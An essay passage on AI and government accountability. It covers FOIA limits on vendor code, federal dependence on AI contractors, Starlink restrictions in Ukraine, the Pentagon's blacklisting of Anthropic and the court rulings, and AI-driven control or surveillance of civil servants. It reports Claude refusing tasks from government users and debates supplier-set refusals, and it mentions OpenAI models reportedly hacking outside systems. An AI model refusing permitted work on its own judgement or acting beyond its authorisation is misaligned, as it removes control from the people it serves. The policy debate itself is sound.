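In the United States, anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that the Act covers only records that an agency "controls". A vendor that licenses a program to the government often keeps control of the source code, so the Act doesn't cover it. Even if the agency controls the code, the vendor can invoke an exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which the Supreme Court widened in 2019. Some governments also promise vendors that they won't treat the software as an ordinary public record.

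This gap is older than AI. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests for information, but requesters could not obtain the records held by the shuttle's main contractor, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much state and local agencies would disclose in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs, used in fields such as bail, policing and child protection. Only Allegheny County, which had commissioned its child-protection tool from university researchers, provided both the algorithm, with the weight of each factor, and substantial detail about how its designers had developed it.

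Trade secrecy was only part of the explanation. Some agencies had never created useful records about their algorithms, and others had not insisted that vendors disclose anything. Agencies can correct both failings without a change in the law.

Federal agencies now publish lists of their AI uses, so outsiders can learn that a system exists, but finding out how it performs is still slow. EFF sued for WISeR's records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September, eight months into the programme. It released over 800 more in October, according to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). The October batch included CMS's warning letters and the companies' replies. These were in an agency's own files, which the Freedom of Information Act was designed to reach, but a request for a contractor's source code would face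 both the control test and the trade-secret exemption.

### How dependent is the US government?

Federal agencies' commitments to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza). The contracts' potential value, a ceiling that agencies may never reach, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. In dollars, the government's dependence on AI contractors is almost entirely military, since the Department of Defense accounts for 98.9% of that ceiling. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had AI contracts worth $138 million.

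How few suppliers the government depends on is less clear. Dawson and colleagues find that large contractors such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton dominate by value, but that 87% of vendors hold only one or two contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir also received 40% of the unclassified spending under a simplified Pentagon buying method meant partly to attract newcomers. That share is weak evidence of dependence because it amounted to only $27 million, $19.6 million of which came from a single award.

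Spending is a crude measure of dependence, because a cheap product can be harder to replace than an expensive one. It can also miss a supplier whose product is built into another company's. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all offer Anthropic's model Claude through products that federal agencies use. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, the government gave agencies six months to phase the model out, but later relented. Goodwin and Salem conclude that a single company could destabilise some of the government's most critical functions.

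They add that nobody can reliably identify software written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the government could never be sure it had removed it all. That is a problem if the software might contain hidden flaws, but it is weak evidence that the government depends on Anthropic, because a finished program keeps running whether or not Anthropic cooperates. A platform that sends each question to Claude would need another model if Anthropic withdrew access, and its users would have to test the new model on each task.

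These switching costs give a supplier power over renewal terms. Suppose an agency would have to spend $6 million (another invented figure) to change vendors, including moving records, retraining staff and running two systems side by side. Over a three-year contract, the existing vendor can charge up to $2 million a year more than a rival before switching saves the agency money. It can also use that advantage to refuse an audit. The cost of switching grows as experienced staff leave. Goodwin and Salem describe AI as a second wave of privatisation. The first wave replaced public employees with private ones, and the second replaces both with software, so an agency that wanted people to do the work again might not find them even at a contractor.

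Existing suppliers do well when contracts are rebid. In February 2026 the government named the first 43 winners of places on Alliant 3, a large contract for general information technology. Twenty-three of them had together received 92.5% of the spending under the previous contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Legacy IT Vendors Command Spots on New GSA Alliant 3 Contract* (2026). This could reflect lock-in or satisfied customers, and 20 other firms also won places.

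The fourth premise therefore holds much better for some purchases than for others. Michigan switched off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check while its caseworkers still knew how to do the job. If Congress ended WISeR now, Medicare's regional contractors could still process claims. A purchase is harder to reverse when an agency has built other systems on top of the vendor's.

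### Starlink in Ukraine

An army that subscribes to a network needs the supplier to keep it running, whereas an air force can fly a jet without asking the manufacturer. The technology analyst Daniel Newman says in Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) that "subscriptions come with a landlord". Musk's refusal to provide Starlink for an attack in Crimea was an early example of this dependence, and Ukraine had a more serious one in October 2026.

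Ukrainian forces use both SpaceX's commercial Starlink service and Starshield, a military-grade version whose biggest customer is the Pentagon. In the middle of the month, Ukrainian officials said that Starshield terminals had stopped working on fast-moving objects. By 15 October the terminals worked in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h. Ukrainian officials said the restrictions complicated strikes on Russian forces and slowed the drones that intercept Russian attacks, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

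Musk has acknowledged restricting the commercial service, writing that Ukraine had broken its terms by using it for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials dispute breaking the terms. The published terms describe Starlink as "not designed or intended" for offensive or defensive weaponry. This wording is stricter than Musk's summary, which allows defensive use, but vaguer than a ban.

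Nobody has established who ordered the limits on Starshield. Musk said the US government owns and controls that system, so the military or the president decides. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters the order came from inside the White House, but did not name who gave it. A senior US official replied that the president had made no such request, which left open whether someone else had. President Zelensky of Ukraine said the US government gave the instruction and SpaceX carried it out. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions, but Starlink is a separate service from Starshield.

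Zelensky announced on 24 October that both services were again running at the speeds Ukraine needed. Three weeks later, the limits on Starshield were back, according to *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026).

The two services support different conclusions. If Musk is right about Starshield, an elected American government used its control of a supplier to restrain an ally. Americans who value civilian control might dislike that decision, but they could vote out whoever made it. On the commercial service, a private company enforced its own reading of its terms during a war. In both cases, Ukraine's elected government lost control of equipment its soldiers depended on and had no vote in the decision.

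Americans have not been able to find out which account is true. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the department or its contractors had contributed to the disruptions. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that he declined, telling lawmakers it was a contractual matter. If the inspector general does not investigate decisions because they were made through contracts, a government can avoid scrutiny by acting through its suppliers.

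Starlink makes no decisions, so it is comparable to AI only in who operates the product. A firm that runs a model on its own servers can slow it, change it or switch it off in the same way. The firm has much less power over a copy that a government runs on its own computers, though the government may still want the firm's updates.

### The case for the vendor

Ukraine also illustrates why governments buy from private firms. Musk claims that its front line would collapse without Starlink. His claim is self-serving, but Ukraine's alarm at losing speed suggests that its forces had no equally good alternative. Sharon Weinberger, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Newsweek that private companies can now use investors' money to develop technology that once only governments could. A state that insisted on building everything itself might keep full control of a worse system,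 leaving citizens with slower benefits or weaker defences.

Competition can limit a supplier's power if the buyer plans for it. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved to bring rival AI companies into its classified systems. CMS assigned different states to different companies, so it can compare their delays and refusals. This arrangement helps CMS more than it helps patients, who can't choose their reviewer.

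Public ownership doesn't guarantee openness either, since governments themselves kept the secrets in SyRI and Robodebt. A contract can require a firm to disclose more than such agencies do voluntarily. The Knight Institute's essay proposes that governments weigh a bidder's openness alongside its price and make data sharing a condition of the contract. Governments could then turn down vendors that want to keep their code secret.

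CMS's letters suggest that contracts can also produce accountability in Bovens's sense. Within three months of the launch, the agency had demanded information from the companies, questioned their conduct and threatened one with a loss of income. A firm at risk of losing payments may respond faster than the department that ran Robodebt did when another department raised legal doubts.

But the companies were answering to CMS, and the public saw the exchange only because EFF went to court. An agency could make much of this information public without a lawsuit by publishing its performance notices as it sends them and securing the right to do so in the contract. It has the best chance of getting that right before it signs, while rivals are still bidding and its own staff can still do the work.

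## Who should set the limits on AI: its makers or elected government?

The Pentagon tried to change its terms with Anthropic when the company's model, Claude, was already running on military systems. Anthropic dropped most of its conditions but refused to drop two, and in February 2026 the government cut the company off. President Trump said Anthropic was trying to dictate how the military fights, and Anthropic told the courts that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

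### The two refused uses

Judge Rita Lin gives the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which software picks a target and launches the strike by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

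In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered more than once to help the military move to another supplier.

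According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to either limit. He later described this as asking for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage terms. Still, if Michael's account is right, it is the best evidence for the government's complaint, because a commander might have had to ask a company for permission during an operation.

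Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Although that designation would treat Claude as a danger, he said he might instead treat it as a necessity and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

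Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

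### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and each designation went to a different court.

| | Section 3252, from defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
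| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Judge Lin set it aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government did not rebut this, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining claim was that the government could not trust Anthropic, based partly on what Michael called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through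 the press".

According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But the government did much more than choose another supplier, and its own lawyers had trouble defending the breadth of its actions. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department conceded the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. Leaving that use open would be odd if officials really feared sabotage.

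The appeals court saw the same events differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), which uses the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating a product to deny its function, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

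Katsas pointed out that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. Its use in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had also led to a dispute. Lin had given both episodes little weight, because one agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The majority was more willing than Lin was to defer to the Pentagon on national security.

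Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the evidence that Anthropic had no remote switch. The majority reasoned that the military could not use systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions of Claude. Because Anthropic decides how to train them, the Pentagon would have to rely on the company again at every upgrade. This is a fair point about dependence, although Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it. The majority also held that the late notice had not harmed Anthropic, and that the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

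Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant subversive, deceptive acts. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The technology trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, discusses the dissent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It says that, in Henderson's view, the majority's reading would treat any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes as certain to manipulate its own product.

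Henderson's reading seems better. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, every software firm manipulates its products, and Congress had little reason to list sabotage separately. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted the new law to apply more broadly. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the earlier, narrower law.

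The two courts disagree on free speech, though. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he tied the designation to the contract clause before Anthropic publicly refused. But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic. Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, and his complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" is relevant evidence of why he did.

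Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive.

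### The case for elected officials

Even if Hegseth broke the law, he may have been right about who should decide how the military uses AI. If a president misuses autonomous weapons, voters can reject him or his party at the next election, but they cannot vote out Anthropic's board. Elected civilians have the right to be wrong about the use of force even when military officers know more, and it would be strange to deny them that right because a software supplier knows more.

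Private limits also add up as the military buys from more companies. If the Pentagon buys from five AI companies and each sets two limits of its own, commanders could face as many as ten rules that no legislature passed. The rules that apply would depend on whose model is in the tool they are using. A company can train its model to refuse a task, whereas a missile works regardless of what its maker thinks of the target. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

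People who like Anthropic's two limits might hate the limits another company sets. For example, a company whose owner sympathised with a hostile government could forbid the use of its model to defend that government's neighbours. Ukraine's trouble with Starlink shows that this is plausible.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, makes a moderate version of the government's case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to military work and then reserving control over lawful uses of its product.

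Anthropic conceded much of this. Amodei accepted in his February statement that the military, "not private companies, makes military decisions". If the government only wanted suppliers without conditions, it could have let the contract lapse, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. The argument from elections justifies ending business with Anthropic, but it is a much weaker justification for trying to ruin the company as a warning to others.

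The argument also assumes that voters can find out what their officials do with AI. Bot Mutiny summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the Pentagon's own Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that the department had filled only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026. Much of what the military does with Claude is classified, so a voter who wanted to punish misuse might never hear of it.

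### What does "lawful" settle?

In its clause, the Pentagon promises to obey whatever law elected representatives have made. That promise is meaningful only where they have made a clear law. Otherwise the clause leaves the decision with the executive, even though it sounds like a concession to democracy.

When the dispute began, no US statute prohibited autonomous weapons in general. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they don't require a person to make the distinction. The main American rule was a Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The defense secretary can rewrite that directive, so a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" because of it is relying on the official whose conduct it wants to limit.

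Surveillance law has more rules but also larger gaps. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers, and the courts have not settled when that requires a warrant. In their brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) stress how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and what AI could do with it.

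The old rules may protect people less than they did, because AI could make mass profiling much cheaper. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to piece together one person's movements, purchases and contacts from data the government may lawfully hold (the figures are invented). At 2,000 hours a year, profiling 330 million people would take 165,000 analysts a full year. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, the bill would be $33 million. The law is the same in both cases, but the cost of labour used to prevent mass profiling, so nobody needed to pass a statute against it.

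A government agency needs some legal power to act, so a statute's silence doesn't automatically authorise it. But the president has constitutional powers over the military, and the executive's own lawyers usually make the first judgement about the extent of those powers. That judgement can be wrong for years without the public knowing. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk with the approval of a secret court. After a leak exposed the programme in 2013, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that Congress had never authorised it. A contract that permitted "all lawful uses" would not have stopped the programme before then.

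### May a supplier refuse?

Suppliers' best argument for setting limits is that the law has gaps. If nobody has decided whether the government may profile the whole population, a company that refuses to help keeps the question open for longer and may bring it to public attention. Anthropic's refusal led to a dispute that newspapers reported, and Americans learned from it that their military wanted no contractual limits on either use.

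Refusing to sell also takes no power from the state. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer barred the sale of its products for lethal injections. American states kept the death penalty, though some had to look for other drugs or methods. Pfizer made the policy harder to carry out and more visible, but the states still decided whether to keep it. If officials can punish such refusals, they control private people's labour as well as public policy, and a government that can conscript any engineer has one fewer obstacle to abuse. Livermore's argument about friction inside government also applies to firms, which can object when officials have stopped doing so.

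Makers may also know things that their customers don't. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits reflected Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not a judgement on how the military ran its operations. A manufacturer that says a parachute is unsafe above a certain weight isn't making defence policy. This argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. The safety objection would disappear if Claude became reliable enough to choose targets, but a model that profiled Americans flawlessly would alarm Anthropic more than one that made mistakes.

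A company's refusal to supply AI for a particular use is a weak check on the government if a rival will supply it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater", though he was not an impartial judge of a competitor. Refusal can stop a use only if every capable company joins in, but it would then be harder to defend, because the government's complaint about a private veto would be much stronger.

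A company that follows its own conscience is also accountable to no one in particular. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions in private negotiations before the public knew they were under discussion. It chose to protect Americans from mass surveillance but allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, a distinction that foreigners might reasonably dispute. It may have set these limits out of conviction, but it also markets itself as the careful AI company. A later board could change the limits, and citizens who rely on Anthropic to protect their privacy have no way to make it do so.

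### Why not leave it to Congress?

Hegseth answers to the president, who appointed him, and Anthropic's executives answer to its board. Neither arrangement gives the public much opportunity to debate limits on AI. Congress has to vote publicly, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. Its laws would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary, and a court could enforce many of them.

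A statute could also have resolved most of the dispute. If Congress had required a person to approve each lethal strike and banned agencies from assembling profiles of Americans without a warrant, "all lawful uses" would have excluded much of what Anthropic feared, and the company would have had little reason to refuse to sign. The Pentagon could not have complained of a private veto, because the legislature would have set the limits.

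At the May hearing, Katsas said that AI three months from then would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a difficulty for laws as well as contracts. A law about a particular model would be out of date before the president signed it, but a law about uses would last longer, because surveillance affects a person in the same way whichever version of Claude is used.

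Congress may not act, or may act badly. It moves slowly, its members lack information about much of what the military does, and it could vote to permit mass surveillance. A bad law would at least leave a record of who voted for it. But the law would not settle whether companies must take part in what it permits, so their right to refuse would remain useful.

By July, a U.S. Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to put protections into the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services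 Committee had approved another.

A separate, more modest bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers, but the bill would not by itself limit what the Pentagon does with their products.

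### The White House accord

In February, President Trump said that no AI company would decide the country's fate, but by September he was praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing." On September 29, he gathered technology executives at the White House to sign what he called a "morally binding" agreement on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

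The two positions are compatible, because the administration wanted full control over the AI it bought but was content to let the companies govern the AI they built. This leaves private firms to decide how much danger to impose on everyone else. Strictly, this isn't delegation, because developing AI was never a government function, but the difference may not matter much to the people exposed to the danger. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but most of the people facing those risks will not be investors.

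The accord, officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, fits on one page. It asks the companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", with checks by evaluators from outside the company and independent supervision at board level among them. It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Basu describes no duty to publish what the auditors find, no timetable for reporting to the government and no penalty for failing an audit. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* calls the standards voluntary. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

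Self-regulation has worked in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the power companies founded their own inspectorate, whose engineers know the plants well and grade them candidly. But a federal regulator backs the inspectorate and can shut a plant down. In 2025, California lawmakers showed that something similar is possible for AI when they passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines for violations.

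The accord does best on information, of Bovens's three elements of accountability, since outside evaluators could learn things that the public can't. It does less for debate, because evaluators can question a company effectively only if its staff speak frankly, and Basu mentions no rule on what employees may tell them and no protection for those who speak up. Basu also doesn't say who would choose the evaluators, and a company that could pick its own would have reason to avoid the toughest.

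### What happens if a company breaks its word?

The accord is weakest on consequences. Board oversight is supposed to provide some, since directors can dismiss executives. OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but agreed to take him back within five days under pressure from staff and investors. Bad publicity can also hurt a company. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But reporters learn of such things by luck, and a company can survive a week of bad coverage. The government had quickly punished an AI company over a contract clause in February, but it asked only for a moral commitment on safety.

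On 12 November a group of nonprofits, including the consumer advocates Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (November 2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity.

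A judge who granted that request would be setting national AI policy under a general business law, which is awkward for anyone who thinks elected officials should set the limits. The plaintiffs can answer that elected legislators wrote the law, and that the federal government has left the companies to police themselves. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can also seek internal documents and question executives under oath, which may benefit them even if they lose.

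## Does AI give elected leaders more control, or less?

The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse an order. Human officials also refuse orders, and more often delay or misread them, so a model that reliably follows orders could give elected leaders more control over government than they have ever had. Defenders of delegation can use this against the argument's second premise. Voters control officials mainly through the leaders they elect, so if software carries out those leaders' wishes more faithfully than staff do, automation should strengthen the public's control.

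A new governor could apply her policy to every benefit claim in the state within a day, because changing a model's instructions is much quicker than retraining officials. She could also use AI to monitor the remaining staff. If a department writes 2,000 memos a day and an aide reads 20 of them (invented figures), the aide sees 1%. A model can read them all and flag those that depart from her policy.

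### A president with an opinion on everything

The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must control everything the executive branch does, chiefly by dismissing people who disobey. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the main limit on this control has been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, many of whom don't know what the president wants or don't want to do it. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

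Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks existing AI could change this. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then have agencies use it to review every memo and recommendation. Aides would periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model where he disagreed. The president would then have an "opinion" on matters no president has time for, such as whether a rule on wetlands permits fits his energy policy.

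Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer who now teaches at Harvard, was sceptical that a model could know a president's wishes. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, he asked how a model could have known whether President Trump wanted a second strike on a boat off Venezuela, when Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted one. Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent to build such a system within five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it probably couldn't build one that worked across the whole government. He claimed only that a model might guess a president's wishes better than distant officials do, and that making a president even 10% more powerful would matter a great deal.

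He thought individual cases would be easier to automate. He said the government could already score every asylum application with a model, and each president could choose how strict or generous to make it. This is a real gain in control, because voters can blame the president for his choice.

In the wetlands example, by contrast, the model would supply a view that the president has never held. The aides who choose which speeches to train it on, and how much weight to give old ones, would have much of the power. Agency staff and voters would struggle to tell the aides' preferences from the president's. DiNapoli (2026), replying to Rozenshtein, warns that a model centred on the Oval Office could reshape government records as well as decisions. Without a record of how aides had trained and corrected the model, nobody could find out later whose idea a rule had been.

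Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic's technical staff, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He says he is far from an AI sceptic, and he thinks governments should use the technology.

### Should officials simply obey?

Goldsmith's brief case for obedience is that the president is elected and the bureaucracy isn't. If voters choose a candidate who promises to raise benefits and officials then stall the increase, the voters don't get what they chose. A president who fully controlled the executive branch also couldn't blame his failures on disloyal staff. Rozenshtein extends this logic as a warning, asking whether a model that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be the "apogee of democratic accountability". Like Livermore, he values friction inside government, and he thinks anyone who likes the idea should imagine the other party's president in charge.

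A very obedient system may also undermine the legislature's intent. Congress sets harsh penalties for some offences assuming that officials, who have never had the staff to pursue every case, will ignore trivial ones. If software could find everyone who had overstayed a visa and start proceedings against them, the president would be carrying out the law as written, but the result would be more severe than Congress had intended.

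It also matters who the next leader is. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, have studied how AI agents might affect democracies already under strain. They assume agents that can do many tasks as well as an expert but still need people to direct them. Such agents could displace a large share of office workers, at least for a time. Lazar and Cuéllar point to evidence that rising inequality makes voters more willing to support leaders who attack democratic freedoms. AI could therefore help bring such a leader to power and then make the government more obedient to that leader. They present this as a risk to guard against, not a forecast, and note that earlier fears that AI-made fakes would destroy democracy have mostly not come true.

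They also define democracy in a way that answers Goldsmith. Citizens delegate power to leaders, but they also need to take part themselves and keep the freedoms of speech and association that let them remove those leaders. A government could carry out its leader's wishes perfectly while weakening both that participation and those freedoms. They think AI agents might help citizens too, but they want societies to rebuild their democratic institutions without relying on that help.

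The two sides of this debate often have different kinds of disobedience in mind. An official who quietly stalls a lawful policy because she dislikes it takes a decision away from the voters, while one who refuses an unlawful order, or reports it to Congress, upholds limits that the voters' representatives set. Obedient software would eliminate both kinds of disobedience. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains that people sometimes refuse because the law protects employees who won't break it, and those who break it may face prosecution under a later president. Employees also exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI agents would have no such fears or loyalties by default, and governments would build them to keep secrets, so leaders might give them the most controversial work. Agents could also finish a job before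 a judge had time to stop it.

An AI model can refuse orders, as a civil servant can. Claude had turned down tasks from government users before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. But the developer decides what its model will refuse, and the government can look for a supplier whose model is more compliant. A civil servant who refuses, by contrast, has sworn an oath to the Constitution and can explain her decision to a congressional committee.

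### Watching the civil service

A leader can get much of the same effect while keeping the human staff. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they think and do. States now collect more data on their own officials, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can therefore find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Drawing on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes, Nagawa concludes that the laws protecting officials' independence need updating.

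The United States has already experimented with this. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and DOGE, its cost-cutting office, used a Meta language model to sort the replies. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a paper for Public Citizen, which opposes AI in rulemaking, cites an April 2025 Reuters report that DOGE was also using AI to search at least one agency's communications for hostility to Trump. Reuters relied on unnamed sources. Rozenshtein points out that federal employees have little legal privacy in their work messages, and that Meta can't withdraw a model it has already released for anyone to run.

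Such a search could silence employees even if it were inaccurate. Suppose that 100 of a department's 10,000 employees have spoken to reporters, and that a model identifies 80 of them but also flags 3% of everyone else (these figures are also invented). It flags 377 people, of whom 297 have not spoken to reporters. This would be useless to a leader who wanted to punish only those who had, but it might satisfy one who wanted silence, because innocent employees would learn to put nothing in writing and report nothing to anyone.

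The public would then lose a source of information about its government just as the leader gained control of that government. Control by those in office means officials do what the leader wants, while accountability means the leader has to answer to the public. Both can increase together, or one can increase while the other decreases.

| Change | Leaders' control over government | Leaders' accountability to the public |
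|---|---|---|
| A model applies a published rule and records its reasons for outsiders to inspect | Rises | Rises |
| A model searches staff messages for disloyalty | Rises | Falls |
| A new law protects officials who report abuses to the legislature | May fall | Rises |
| A vendor changes a system's settings without telling the agency | Falls | Falls |

A defender of delegation who shows that software obeys has therefore answered only part of the argument. The same tool can have different effects depending on who sees the results. An agency could search its records for officials who take bribes or turn away minority claimants. Requiring it to report the findings to an independent inspector might improve accountability.

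### How have US agencies used AI to make rules?

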